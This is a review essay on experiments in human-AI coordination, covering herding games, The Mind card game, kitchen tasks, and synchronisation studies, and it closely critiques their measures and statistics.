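In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (November 2026) compared three policies in a herding game. A student and an artificial agent each controlled a herder on a walled field of 120 by 90 metres. Together they had to drive three, four or five cows into a circular zone at the centre as quickly as possible. The cows stood still until a herder came within 10 metres, then moved away from it. Students saw the field from their herder's position and steered with a keyboard and mouse. They could stop, but otherwise moved at a constant 5 metres per second.

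Earlier recordings had shown that people herd a cow in two phases. They first walk round to a point behind the cow, on the far side from the zone, and stay out of range so as not to scare it too early. Then they walk towards the cow and push it ahead of them. All three agents reproduced this movement with the same equation for their heading:

φ″ = −bφ′ + G + T + O

Here φ is the direction in which the agent is heading, φ′ is how fast that direction is changing, and φ″ is how quickly the turn speeds up or slows down. The term −bφ′ damps the turn, so that the agent settles on a new direction instead of swinging past it. G turns the agent towards the point behind the chosen cow:

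G = −k(φ − θ)(e^(−c₁d) + c₂)

Here, θ is the direction of that point, d is its distance, and k, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The pull is stronger when the agent is further off course or closer to the point. T turns the agent away from the chosen cow so that it walks round it, and fades once the agent is nearly lined up behind the cow. O is the sum of similar repulsions from the zone, the other cows and the student's herder. Because the agents shared this equation, they differed only in which cow they went for.

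The rule-based agent followed a policy the group had derived from recordings of people. It compared the angles between itself and each cow, measured from the centre of the zone, and went for the nearest cow that was not closer to the other herder. If two cows were within 20 degrees of each other, it went for the outer one first and collected the inner one on the way back. In single-player rounds with three cows, an earlier version of this rule correctly predicted the order in which people took the cows about 79% of the time. In his thesis, bin Kamruddin (2025) reports that simple rules could also reproduce how two people herding together adjust to each other.

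The self-play agent was a neural network that learned by reinforcement, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn reward. It earned a reward for each cow it brought in, lost twice as much for each one that escaped, and received a tiny penalty for every time step. It trained with other learners of the same kind. The "human-sensitive" agent had the same network, rewards and amount of training, but it trained with the rule-based agent. Its name overstates its link to human behaviour, since no person took part in its training and the only link was the rule its partner followed.

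The analysis covers 62 students, of whom 22 worked with the rule-based agent and 20 with each of the other two. Each student played 24 rounds with a single agent, and the first six were practice. The students knew their partner was artificial, but not which policy it followed.

### Measuring choices and paths

The researchers compared every herder, human or artificial, with people who had played the same rounds in human pairs. They had recordings of 21 people in each of the two starting positions.

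Decision overlap measures how similar two herders' choices of cow were, including their order. Fifty times a second, the game recorded which cows a herder was driving as a row of ones and zeros. In a five-cow round, 0 1 0 0 0 means the herder was driving the second cow. The researchers compared these records using dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of either record until the two match as well as possible, without changing the order of events. Without this stretching, a herder who made the same choices as another but slightly later would seem to disagree much of the time. With it, a herder who drove cow 2 for four seconds and then cow 5 for six would perfectly match one who drove cow 2 for eight seconds and then cow 5 for three, but neither would match a herder who drove cow 5 first.

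The distance between the two records is the mismatch that remains after stretching. The researchers divided this distance by the product of the records' lengths, subtracted the result from 1 to get a score, and averaged the scores over the 21 people. A score of 1 means the same choices in the same order.

This formula does not fit the paper's results. Two 30-second records contain 1,500 rows each, so their lengths multiply to 2.25 million. Even two herders who never drove the same cow would have at most about 1,500 mismatched rows, so almost every score would lie between 0.99 and 1. Yet the reported differences between groups reach 0.060. The researchers probably shortened the records or rescaled the scores in a way the paper does not mention, so readers cannot tell how many cows or seconds a difference of 0.05 represents. Under the formula, the same proportion of mismatched rows also lowers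 the score more in shorter rounds. A team that finished faster than the human pairs might therefore score lower just because it was faster, and the paper gives no completion times.

For paths, the researchers divided the field into a grid and, for each round, marked every cell that contained more than 10 recorded positions from the human pairs. A herder's path overlap is the share of their positions that fell in marked cells, adjusted for how many cells they visited. This definition of a typical path is generous because a herder covers one metre in ten recordings, so a single person crossing a cell could be enough to mark it.

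### How little the students differed

The agents differed clearly on both measures, but the students who worked with them hardly differed. The table shows differences in overlap with the human pairs. The last column gives the scores of the students who worked with each agent.

| Comparison | Agents' choices, five cows | Agents' paths, all rounds | Students' choices, five cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based minus human-sensitive | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.052 (p about 0.04) |
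| Rule-based minus self-play | 0.060 | 0.118 | Not significant (p = 1.00) |
| Human-sensitive minus self-play | 0.031 | 0.049 | Not significant (p = 0.11) |

Unsurprisingly, the rule-based agent resembled people most, since the group had derived its rule from people playing this game and adapted it for two herders in the same study that supplied the human pairs. The order of the other two agents is more informative, because it suggests that learning alongside a human-like partner makes an agent's own choices more human-like.

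The students' paths did not differ significantly between the three agents. Their choices differed significantly only in rounds with five cows, where students beside the human-sensitive agent chose less typically than those beside the rule-based one. This is weak evidence that the partner's policy changed what people did. The researchers corrected for comparing three pairs of agents, but not for testing three, four and five cows separately. Correcting for that too would raise the p-value for the overall difference between the groups in five-cow rounds from 0.031 to about 0.09, which is not significant.

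The result also contradicts bin Kamruddin and colleagues' prediction that students would behave least typically beside the self-play agent, whose choices were the least human-like. Those students scored about the same as the ones beside the rule-based agent. The researchers speculate that they compensated for their partner's unusual choices, while students beside the human-sensitive agent may have been less engaged or may have left decisions to a partner they considered highly capable. Deference would be fairly easy to check, because the recordings show which cows each herder drove, and students who left more of the work to the agent should have driven fewer.

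The students may have behaved differently with different partners even though the study found no other differences. With about 20 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is large. Two groups can also differ from each other but be equally far from the average human pair, in different directions. The paper acknowledges that the agents all moved in the same way, which gave students little reason to change their paths.

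### Earlier herding experiments

People changed their behaviour much more in an earlier version of the task, where the sheep kept wandering off and there was a better strategy to discover. In *Human social motor solutions for human-machine interaction in dynamical task contexts*, Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues (2019) had pairs keep a small herd of virtual sheep inside a circle. Beginners usually divide the field between them, and each chases whichever sheep on their side has strayed furthest. This often fails when the task is harder. Some pairs then discover that they can contain the herd by both swinging back and forth around it, which brings them close to the best possible score.

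The group later reviewed this work in *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* (Nalepka, Patil and colleagues, 2025). In the 2019 experiments, some participants played with another beginner, some with a human expert and some with an agent that ran a model of human herding. Those who played with the agent performed about as well as those who played with the expert. Their swinging movements also synchronised with the agent's, either in step or in alternation, as happens between two people. All players appeared as similar avatars, and 63% of the agent's partners believed it was a person. Their behaviour may therefore reflect this belief as well as the agent's movements.

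An agent that already knows the swinging strategy can lead beginners to it, but in *Emergence of efficient coordinated solutions despite differences*, some beginners discovered it with a virtual partner that was incapable of it. A partner's behaviour can therefore make a solution easier to find without determining whether people find it. The cow-herding game may have had no comparable strategy to discover. It has at most five cows, and they stand still until someone approaches, so almost any sensible order of herding them works.

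A partner's effect can also last after the partner has gone. Rigoli, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of dynamical perceptual-motor primitives and deep reinforcement learning*, used artificial agents to train beginners in herding. Agents modelled on human experts trained them as well as real experts did, and participants preferred these agents to ones trained by reinforcement learning. According to the 2025 review by Nalepka and colleagues, people trained by the modelled agents later did well in new herding tasks with other people who had received the same training. For training, this later performance matters more than a high score achieved with the agent, which might come from the agent doing most of the work.

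The reinforcement learners in that study performed better than people in simulation, but when they played with people, they performed worse than the human experts and the modelled agents. *Assessing human-like artificial-agents from dynamical models of human perceptual-motor behaviour* (Rigoli, 2024) found that such learners can move much as people do when they only have to walk a route, but were less human-like and less effective with people in more complex shared tasks.

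### Conventions that strangers cannot guess

An agent can play very well with a copy of itself and badly with a stranger because self-play rewards any agreement that works, however arbitrary. Suppose two herders start equally far from two cows. If both go for the same cow, they waste time, so agents that train together soon settle on a split, such as the herder who starts on the left always taking the northern cow. Another training run might settle on the southern cow and score just as well. A newcomer who guesses will be right half the time. If a task contains five independent choices like this, the newcomer has a 1 in 32 chance of guessing them all correctly.

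Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, call such a convention a "secret handshake". They add that self-play agents train with partners about as skilled as themselves. An agent that has never trained with a slow or mistaken partner has had no chance to learn to recover from a late response. The problem matters most in zero-shot coordination, where partners must work together without prior practice as a team.

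In the cow-herding game, students could see the other herder and change course when it did something unexpected. A wrong guess delayed them by a few seconds, which may be why the self-play agent affected them so little. Simmons and colleagues used a version of the computer game Lunar Lander, in which a wrong guess can cause a crash. One player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone, and both have to act in real time.

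Their solution is to train the agent beside simulated partners with some human limitations. These partners see the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and need a short pause before their next action. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. In a pilot, 20 people playing alone pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second on average. The limited partners, also playing alone, pressed them 1.62 times a second, while simulated players without the limits pressed them 6.12 times. The limited partners were less like people in other respects. For example, they corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, while people took 286.

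Simmons and colleagues then paired their agent with simulated partners made by other methods. It scored 27.5 points more with these unfamiliar partners than agents that had learned jointly with a single partner. It did no better than agents trained with large, varied populations of ordinary simulated partners. Variety alone may therefore prevent agents from relying on conventions that work only with familiar partners about as well as realistic human limits do, at least when the new partner is another program.

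These games do not show how people would respond to the agents. The paper describes a planned study in which 100 people would play 20 rounds with each of four agents, and 20 rounds alone before and after. The solo rounds would provide a baseline and could show whether people keep habits they learned with an agent when they play alone. However, the planned main analysis compares scores.

Tests with people support training agents beside human-like partners. The 2025 review by Nalepka and colleagues describes a 2019 kitchen game by Carroll and colleagues, in which two players cook together. Agents trained beside a learned model of human play coordinated better with people than self-play agents did. They also did better than the human model itself, even though that model imitated people more closely.

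### When people keep to their own plan

People can also respond to an unfamiliar partner by avoiding the need to coordinate with it. In another kitchen game, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues asked 20 people to cook and deliver onion soup with a helper agent (*Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, 2023). Participants could take a bowl from a passing station, which fitted the helper's plan, or from their own dispenser, which let them work independently.

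Only six people adapted to the helper by taking the bowl from the passing station, and two of them finished the task. All ten who used their own dispenser finished. The paper does not account for the other four participants. The instructions told participants they were expected to adapt to the helper, so at least half of them either ignored this or understood it differently.

If the source of the bowl made no difference to success, results this lopsided among these 16 people would occur only about once in 120 times. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but adapting to the helper may not have caused the failures. Participants chose their own bowls, and those already confused about the game might have been more likely to take whatever the helper offered. The experiment shows that whether people follow the partner's plan is a poor measure of successful teamwork when they can finish the job without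 it.

Bhambri and colleagues compared this condition with one in which participants followed a set plan and the game highlighted their next action in red. Everyone finished with the set plan, and much faster. The main text gives times of 46 seconds with the plan and 93 seconds without it, while the appendix gives averages of 52 and 82 seconds for active play. The researchers attribute the extra time to the effort of adapting to the helper, but highlighting the next action would probably speed people up with or without a partner. Participants rated the task only somewhat more demanding without a set plan, with an average of 3.1 on a scale where 1 meant far more demanding and 4 meant equally demanding.

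### Following a slower partner

Students in the cow-herding game moved at a fixed speed, so they could not match a slow or fast partner. Players can do this in the mirror game, an exercise from improvised theatre and dance in which two people copy each other's movements. *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* (Knorr, Bremer and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual reality version. Participants faced an avatar controlled by either another person or an artificial agent, and the experimenters switched between the two from round to round without telling them. In each round, participants had to lead, follow or improvise together with no set leader. The agent combined two neural networks trained on recorded human movements, one for following and one for leading.

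The agent moved more slowly than people did in all three conditions, and participants moved more slowly when they followed the agent than when they followed a person (p = 0.015). The instructions largely required them to slow down, because they were told to reproduce their partner's movements as precisely as possible. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would choose to slow down.

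The improvised rounds are more informative because nobody assigned the roles. When two people improvised, each led about half the time. With the agent, people led more than they followed. They did not seem to notice, since in a questionnaire they rated leading and following as about equal with both kinds of partner (5.4 for the agent and 5.2 for people, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 5 meant an even balance).

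Participants may not have preferred to lead, however. The agent moved most slowly when improvising, so they may have led because someone had to start the movements. Participants also guessed correctly in about 74% of rounds whether their partner was human, so some may have led because they thought their partner was a machine.

### Agents that take the person into account

Some agents use information about what their human partner is doing or likely to do. Researchers usually judge such an agent by the team's score, which measures the agent's effect on the person's behaviour only indirectly.

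In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an agent doesn't know its partner's chosen target. In their game, a person and an agent collected points by intercepting moving targets, with at most 5 available at once in some rounds and at most 15 in others. An agent named Ignorant planned its best route without knowing which target the person had clicked on. Four other agents left that target alone. Omit made no other change, Divide also kept to the half of the field away from the person, Delay also waited before choosing a new target, and Bottom-Feeder also went for the targets worth least. Each of the 287 participants played with two of the five agents and then chose the one they preferred.

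| | At most 5 targets | At most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest team score | Ignorant, closely followed by Omit | Omit and Ignorant, about equal |
| Highest score for the person | With Delay | With Bottom-Feeder |
| Lowest score for the person | With Ignorant | With Ignorant |
| How often people chose Ignorant | 20% of pairings | 23% of pairings |
| How often people chose Omit | 65% of pairings | 62% of pairings |

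People scored least beside the Ignorant agent, which often intercepted targets they were already chasing. The same decisions would therefore have earned them fewer points, so their lower scores do not show that they played worse or more cautiously. The differences in people's scores were smaller when more targets were available, which fits the explanation that they lost points to interceptions. Records of what people clicked on, and how often they changed their minds, would separate a change in their play from a loss of targets. Mayer and colleagues counted the agents' "steals" but report no such measure of people's choices.

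A high team score is not enough, because people may not want to work with the agent that achieves it. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's score predicted which agent people chose. They preferred agents whose scores were close to their own and, when targets were scarce, agents that stole fewer targets. Ignorant raised the team's score by doing more of the work itself, but people who can choose their partner would rarely choose it. This trade-off is avoidable, since Omit matched or nearly matched Ignorant's team score and people liked it far better.

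In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) introduced an agent designed to steer its team towards better ways of working. They first trained a pool of simulated teams, giving each agent extra reward when its action made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, such as by putting an ingredient where another cook could reach it. A second network learned to recognise which of these teams the current play most resembled. The final agent earned a bonus whenever its team's play came to resemble that of the more successful teams.

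Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people in three kitchen layouts. Ten people played one-on-one with it, and the other 20 played in pairs, with the agent as a third team member. Everyone also played with two other agents, which had trained with varied partners but had no steering. The steering agent's teams scored significantly higher in four of 12 comparisons. In a layout that required a long chain of steps, people playing one-on-one with it averaged 251.4 points, compared with 217.0 and 173.7 with the other agents. In a layout where players depended on each other for ingredients, three-member teams with the steering agent averaged 479.1 points, compared with 435.1 and 423.0 with the other agents.

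The agent might have adapted to people more skilfully while they played as they would have with any partner, so better scores do not establish that it steered anyone. The game also waited for every player's move before it advanced, which removed the time pressure that makes a partner's hesitation a disadvantage. The researchers released recordings of the 90 games that the three-member teams played, which should make it possible to check whether the same two people moved ingredients or divided the work differently when they played with the steering agent.

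## Experiments in which timing is the only signal

People in the herding and kitchen games could watch what their partner was doing. In the card game The Mind, players cannot communicate, and the main clue to a partner's hand is how long the partner waits before playing. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) had 150 people play a two-player version online with artificial partners.

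At each of a game's ten levels, two players must together play all their cards in ascending order. At level 1, each player receives one card from a deck numbered 1 to 100. At level 2, each receives two cards from a fresh deck, and so on up to ten, for a total of 110 cards. Players see their own cards, the cards on the table and the number of cards their partner still holds. There are no turns, so players put down their lowest card whenever they think it comes next. If the partner still holds a lower card, the play counts as an error, and the computer plays all the partner's lower cards. Participants could earn a bonus of up to two dollars, which depended equally on speed and accuracy.

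Silence carries information in this game because a player with a low card has a reason to play it soon. If the last card was 20 and the partner has done nothing for several seconds, the partner probably doesn't hold 21 or 22.

### Two ways of deciding when to play

Some of the partners used a linear strategy, waiting a fixed time for every unit of the gap between the last card and their own:

wait = τ(a − c)

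Here a is the player's lowest card, c is the last card played and τ is the tempo, in seconds per unit. The study set the tempo at 0.5 seconds, so a linear player who holds 40 when the last card was 20 waits 10 seconds. Two linear players never make an error if they have the same tempo, but they can if their tempos differ. If the last card was again 20, a player with a tempo of 0.3 who held 50 would play it after 9 seconds, half a second before a partner with a tempo of 0.5 played 39.

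Other partners used a Bayesian strategy, which treats silence as evidence. A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each card k that could be the partner's lowest, and revises these probabilities as the silence continues:

P(k, given silence until time t) ∝ P(k) × S(t, k)

P(k) is the starting probability, which depends only on which cards are left and how many the partner holds. S is the chance that a partner whose lowest card is k would still be silent:

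S(t, k) = exp(−[t / (τ(k − c))]^γ)

A partner with a low card is unlikely to stay silent for long. The shape parameter γ sets how the partner's urge to play changes over time. The urge grows when γ is above 1, and the study used 2. The Bayesian player plays its card as soon as the probability that it is lower than the partner's lowest card reaches a threshold, which the study set at 0.85.

Suppose again that the last card was 20 and the player holds 40, with one card left in each hand. The partner cannot hold a card below 20, because it would already be on the table. That leaves 79 possible cards, 60 of them above 40, so the player starts out 76% confident that 40 comes next. If the partner hasn't played, that confidence rises to 79% after one second, 82% after two and 85% after about 3.15, when the player acts. By then, a partner with 25 would have only a 20% chance of not having played,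 compared with 67% for a partner with 30 and 98% for one with 60.

The Bayesian player waits almost seven seconds less than the linear one, but accepts a 15% chance of an error. The threshold therefore measures caution. Raising it to 95% would lengthen the wait to just over eight seconds.

A player using the Bayesian strategy misjudges a partner who uses the same strategy. With one card each and 20 on the table, a player holding any card from 21 to 32 is more than 85% confident and plays at once, but assumes that its partner waits longer for higher cards in this range. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated player would also consider how the partner reasons.

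Both strategies came in a fixed version and a calibrating version. Fixed partners kept the same tempo throughout, while calibrating partners updated it after each card:

new τ = 0.7 × old τ + 0.3 × (time waited / card gap)

If the person waited 8 seconds to play a card 10 above the last one, the observed tempo would be 0.8 seconds per unit of difference between the cards. A partner with a tempo of 0.5 would then change it to 0.59, so a linear partner would wait 11.8 seconds instead of 10 to play a card 20 above the last one. The fifth kind of partner was random, with a 50% chance of playing in each second whatever its card. Thirty people played with each kind.

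### Which strategy people followed

Yang and colleagues fitted several models to each person's waiting times and chose the best one for each game. The models included the strategies above and a constant-wait model, in which a person's typical wait does not depend on the cards.

| Partner | Best-fitting strategy | Change during the game |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Constant wait | Success rate rose, but not significantly |
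| Linear, fixed | Constant wait | Success rate rose (p < 0.01) |
| Linear, calibrating | Bayesian | People's errors fell from 18.8% to 12.6% (p = 0.011) |
| Bayesian, fixed | Bayesian | Faster play, not significant (p = 0.08) |
| Bayesian, calibrating | Bayesian | People's errors fell from 14.6% to 10.7% (p = 0.014); faster play, not significant (p = 0.35) |

The researchers conclude that people reason about silence in a Bayesian way, but this holds for three of the five partners. The fixed linear partner is a striking exception because its silence is the most informative. With this partner, 3.15 seconds of silence rule out every card from 21 to 26. People who were good at reading silence should have used this information, but a constant wait described their behaviour better.

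The model comparison also doesn't establish whether people responded to the silence. Unlike the linear model, the Bayesian model uses both the number of cards the partner has left and how long the partner has been silent. Someone who played quickly when the odds were good and slowly when they were bad, without learning anything from the silence, might still fit the Bayesian model best. The study did not include a model that used the starting odds but ignored silence, which would have tested this.

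The comparison did penalise complexity, using the Akaike information criterion, which adds 2 to a model's score for every adjustable number. The lowest score is best. The Bayesian model has four or five such numbers and the constant-wait model has two. Under a stricter criterion, the best-scoring strategy was of the same type in 80.3% of games and tended to be simpler in the rest.

Of the 150 participants, 35 said they waited longer for higher cards, which is closer to the linear strategy, and 33 said they paid attention to their partner's timing. Another 10 mentioned counting or explicit timing, 13 said they relied on intuition, and the rest gave no usable answer. Such accounts are a poor guide to what people did, but they don't suggest that interpreting a partner's silence was the usual approach.

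People achieved their best combination of speed and accuracy with Bayesian partners. Yang and colleagues suggest that people expect a partner to behave this way. A simpler explanation for the speed is that Bayesian partners wait less, which shortens the game whatever the person expects.

### Whether people adapted to their partner

A person who plays faster as the game goes on may have learned to read their partner, or may have become impatient. Impatience should lead to more errors, so faster play is a sign of better coordination only if accuracy doesn't fall. Similarly, a person who makes fewer errors may just have become more cautious.

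Raw waiting times are also hard to compare because a player holding 55 has more reason to wait after a 12 than after a 42. The researchers therefore divided each wait by the card gap, which shrinks on average from about 34 at level 1 to about 5 at level 10. But this distorts the results for people who wait a constant time. Someone who always waited 3 seconds would go from 0.09 seconds per unit at level 1 to 0.6 at level 10, and would seem to have slowed down sevenfold. For partners to whom people responded with a constant wait, this measure could hide a real increase in speed.

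People made fewer errors over time with the two calibrating partners, which is the clearest evidence of learning. Yang and colleagues compared the first and last thirds of each player's 55 cards and attributed each error to whoever had played too early. With linear partners, people's errors fell from about 3.4 to 2.3 per 18 cards. The partners' own error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, which the researchers take as a sign that the people had adapted.

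That conclusion is plausible, though a calibrating partner can also reduce a person's errors by itself. If it speeds up to match a fast player, it gets rid of its low cards before the player can make a mistake. But it would probably then make more errors itself, so its steady error rate is evidence against this explanation, though not enough to rule it out.

Fixed partners avoid the problem because only the person can change. People's success rate rose significantly with the fixed linear partner. They may simply have waited longer, since this partner is slow and most people seem to have used a constant wait. General practice may have helped too, because success also tended to rise with the random partner, whose timing has no pattern to learn.

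The AI players in the study seemed to adapt less than people did. Some were language models that received the game as text, and others were agents that used the same screen as the participants. GPT-6's error rate stayed at about 9.5% with the calibrating linear partner and fell from 10.0% to 7.2% with the Bayesian one. It started with fewer errors than people finished with, so it had less room to improve. With the Bayesian partner, its error rate fell by about the same proportion as people's, but it played only ten games with each partner. Some models that played by text seemed to respond to how often they were asked whether to wait, rather than to how many seconds had passed.

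### Reaction times that follow a partner's

A partner's timing can affect a person's even in tasks that leave no time for reasoning. In *Reaction time coupling in a joint stimulus-response task*, Schielen, Verhaegh and colleagues (2022) gave people 750 milliseconds to press whichever of three coloured buttons matched a cue. Behind the cue, a video showed another person's hand reaching for a button. The hand started moving between 200 milliseconds before the cue and 100 milliseconds after it.

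For every millisecond the hand started later, participants responded about 0.27 milliseconds later. In two further experiments, the figures were 0.26 and 0.24 milliseconds. Across the full range of 300 milliseconds, this amounts to a delay of about 80 milliseconds. The correlation was only 0.20, so the hand's timing accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's response times.

The partners were human, although the paper calls them agents. The researchers edited recordings of six people and told participants the video was live. Most of the participants they asked later were not entirely sure it was. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people respond to a partner they know to be artificial.

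Schielen and colleagues tested whether people follow partners they like or partners who are good at the task. They made some partners likable by having them cooperate in 80% of rounds of a money game, and others unpleasant by having them cooperate in only 20%. Separately, they had the partner's hand reach for the right button either 80% or 20% of the time. People's timing followed the accurate hands more closely than the inaccurate ones, but whether they liked the partner made no difference. Participants had noticed how the partners behaved. In the first experiment, their ratings of likable and unpleasant partners differed by 45 points out of 100, while those of accurate and inaccurate partners differed by only 17.

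People probably did not wait on purpose to see where an accurate hand was going, because they responded faster on average with accurate hands (505 milliseconds) than with inaccurate ones (529 milliseconds). But an accurate hand also points to the right button. People who used this cue would respond faster on average, and would respond later when the hand moved later. The result may therefore reflect reliance on the cue as much as any tendency to copy another person's timing.

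The third experiment helps to separate the effect of a partner's competence from that of the hand's usefulness as a cue. Every hand now chose the right button half the time, and partners showed their competence in a quiz instead. People's timing still followed the more competent partners slightly more closely (p = 0.040). The effect was about a third as large as before, which suggests that the hand's usefulness explained most of the earlier effect.

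### Keeping time with people and machines

People's timing can move towards a partner's without any intention to follow, an effect called automatic entrainment. The best evidence for it here is *The roles of musical expertise and sensory feedback in beat keeping*, in which pairs of people tapped a beat that each had to maintain for themselves. Both musicians and non-musicians drifted into synchrony with their partner, whether or not the partner was keeping good time. Non-musicians kept the beat worse when they could hear another non-musician. All the partners were human, so the study does not establish that machines have the same effect.

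According to the review *Interactional synchrony*, few studies have compared human and artificial partners directly. In one that did, preschool children drummed more accurately with a person than with a computer. In *Can a human sing with an unseen artificial partner?*, adults who sang with either a hidden human singer or a voice synthesiser stayed closer to the human's timing and anticipated it more. The human may simply have been easier to follow, because a live singer can adjust to a partner who is early or late.

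Experimenters can remove this difference by programming how much the artificial partner adjusts. *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization* describes a method used by Repp and Keller, in which people tapped along with a computer-generated sound that corrected its timing in response to their taps. Setting the strength of this correction let the experimenters measure how much people's adjustments depended on their partner's.

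In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* (Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel, 2019), moving in time with a robot had little effect on people's later behaviour. The 53 participants sat with a real robot and moved their heads either in time with it or deliberately out of time. Half led the movements and half followed. In the next task, person and robot each responded to squares of one colour by turning their heads to one side. People were 15 milliseconds faster when a square appeared on their own side of the screen (431 against 446). Researchers call this the joint Simon effect, and some use it to measure how far people take a partner into account.

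Synchrony changed neither the size of this effect nor how much money people offered the robot in a separate game. The only difference was in overall speed. People who had followed the robot responded more slowly after moving out of time with it than after moving in time (451 against 435 milliseconds, p = 0.014), while those who had led showed no significant difference. Several followers said that they found it tiring to watch the robot while planning a different movement, so tiredness may explain their slower responses.

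A partner's willingness to adjust can matter more than synchrony. In *The fruits of our labour* (McEllin, Felber and Michael, 2022), 56 people drummed with two partners who started at a different tempo from their own. One partner could hear the participant and adapt, while the other could not and kept drifting out of time. A member of the research team played both partners from the next room. Half the participants believed both partners could hear them, and the other half believed neither could.

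Participants then pressed a key repeatedly to earn points for each partner and could stop whenever they liked. The paper's confidence intervals imply the following average numbers of presses.

| What participants believed | For the adaptive partner | For the unadaptive partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners could hear them | 256 | 203 | 53 |
| Partners could not hear them | 235 | 217 | 18 |

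People made less effort for a partner who failed to adapt, especially if they thought the partner could have adapted. According to the paper's summary, the effect occurred only when people believed the partner was unwilling to adapt, but in the drumming experiment the smaller difference, when they believed the partner was unable to, was also significant (p = 0.006). People therefore seem to respond both to being out of time and to what they infer from it about the partner. These experiments don't show that people would hold an artificial partner responsible in the same way.

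### What people read into a pause

A pause can suggest thought, doubt or distraction, depending on what the observer knows about the partner and the task. *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* models how people work out what is happening in someone else's mind. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, people can use the length of a pause alone to estimate how long someone was distracted. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others’ preferences* (2021), participants drew conclusions from how long others took to choose, and took account of whether the person choosing was cautious or careless.

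People make similar judgements about machines. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), people compared pairs of robot movements that differed in a single feature. Shorter pauses and a faster approach made the robot seem more confident, while longer pauses made it seem more hesitant or fearful. These opinions may not lead people to wait longer or keep more distance from the robot.

The chatbot experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that people can form opinions about a delay without changing their behaviour. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 thought the AI was thinking or processing, and about one in seven suspected a technical problem. Only 12 described changing how they used the chatbot, for example by putting more into each request. Unlike a player in The Mind, a chatbot user has little to gain from interpreting the pause, because the answer appears anyway.

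People changed their behaviour when a robot paused during a game. In *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking* (Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues, 2025), 17 people played noughts and crosses with a humanoid robot. It was a Wizard of Oz study, meaning that a hidden researcher triggered the robot's movements. In some rounds, the robot's hand stopped just above the board for 4 or 10 seconds before it put down its ball. A control group saw no pauses.

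During the pauses, participants looked at the robot's face far more than at other times (23% of the time against 3% in the first round with a pause). They seem to have been looking for an explanation, although the face never moved or gave any information. Their own turns averaged 4.6 seconds without pauses, 6.1 seconds with the 4-second pause and 5.3 seconds with the 10-second pause. Only the difference between no pause and the 4-second pause was significant.

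The longer pause did not slow people more than the shorter one, as it should have if they were simply matching their partner's tempo. They may have taken a short pause as a sign of careful play and a long one as a fault. But each group had only five or six people, so a few naturally slow players could have produced the same pattern. Turn length also showed no clear trend from round to round, so there is little sign that people adapted gradually.

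### Telling entrainment, inference and strategic waiting apart

A person who waits longer with a slow partner may have unintentionally matched its pace, inferred something from its silence, or waited on purpose. Waiting on purpose can serve to gather information or influence the partner. One player of The Mind reported pausing between cards to make the partner slow down. This could work only with a partner that calibrated its timing to the player's, not with one whose timing was fixed.

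These explanations predict different behaviour in The Mind. Entrainment should make people slower with a slow partner, even if its timing doesn't depend on its cards. Inference should make people more likely to play the longer the partner waits, because the partner is less likely to hold a low card. Strategic waiting should be most common when people think the partner can respond to it.

The Mind comes closest of the designs above to separating them, because the researchers know exactly what each partner's silence means and whether the partner can adapt. But it doesn't control what players believe. The drumming study did, by independently varying whether partners could hear the participants and whether participants believed they could be heard.

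Researchers could combine the two in one experiment and tell players that some pauses are connection delays. These delays carry no information about the partner's cards, so players who draw inferences from pauses should not become more confident as a delay continues. If they still waited longer before playing their next card, entrainment would be the more likely cause. Telling only some players that their partner adjusts to their tempo would then reveal strategic waiting, if the partner behaved the same way for everyone.

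## Experiments that change what people believe about the partner

Researchers can change what people believe about a partner while keeping its behaviour constant. For example, they can tell players that a pause is only a connection delay, which changes how players interpret the pause. They can also tell some people that the partner is a person and others that it is an AI, then compare what the two groups do. If nothing else differs between the groups, any difference in their behaviour comes from the description.

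Few studies fully meet this standard. The "AI" often differs from the human partner in skill, voice or location as well as in name, and some participants don't believe what they are told. Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the AI, let researchers study a partner that nobody has built yet. But they are especially vulnerable because the hidden person is often a trained member of the research team, while the human partner in the comparison group is an ordinary participant.

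### The same program under two labels

Wen and Hsieh (2015), in *Neuroimaging of the joint Simon effect with believed biological and non-biological co-actors*, used a computer program that behaved identically whether participants believed it was a computer or a person. They studied the joint Simon effect, the quicker response to signals on one's own side that Heijnen and colleagues measured beside a robot. Each of the 36 participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button when a circle of their colour appeared on the left or right. The program responded to the other colour after a random delay of 300 to 450 milliseconds. Participants knew in one condition that they were working with a computer, and in another thought their partner was a person they had just met and spoken to over an intercom.

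Average response times were about the same with the supposed person, with the computer and alone (p = 0.62). Participants were faster for circles on their own side with the supposed person (p = 0.01) and the computer (p < 0.001), but not alone (p = 0.24). The human label did increase activity in a brain region involved in thinking about other people's beliefs. Wen and Hsieh note that earlier studies found the joint Simon effect only when people believed their partner was human. Their data don't resolve the disagreement, because the test of whether the effect differed between the three conditions fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

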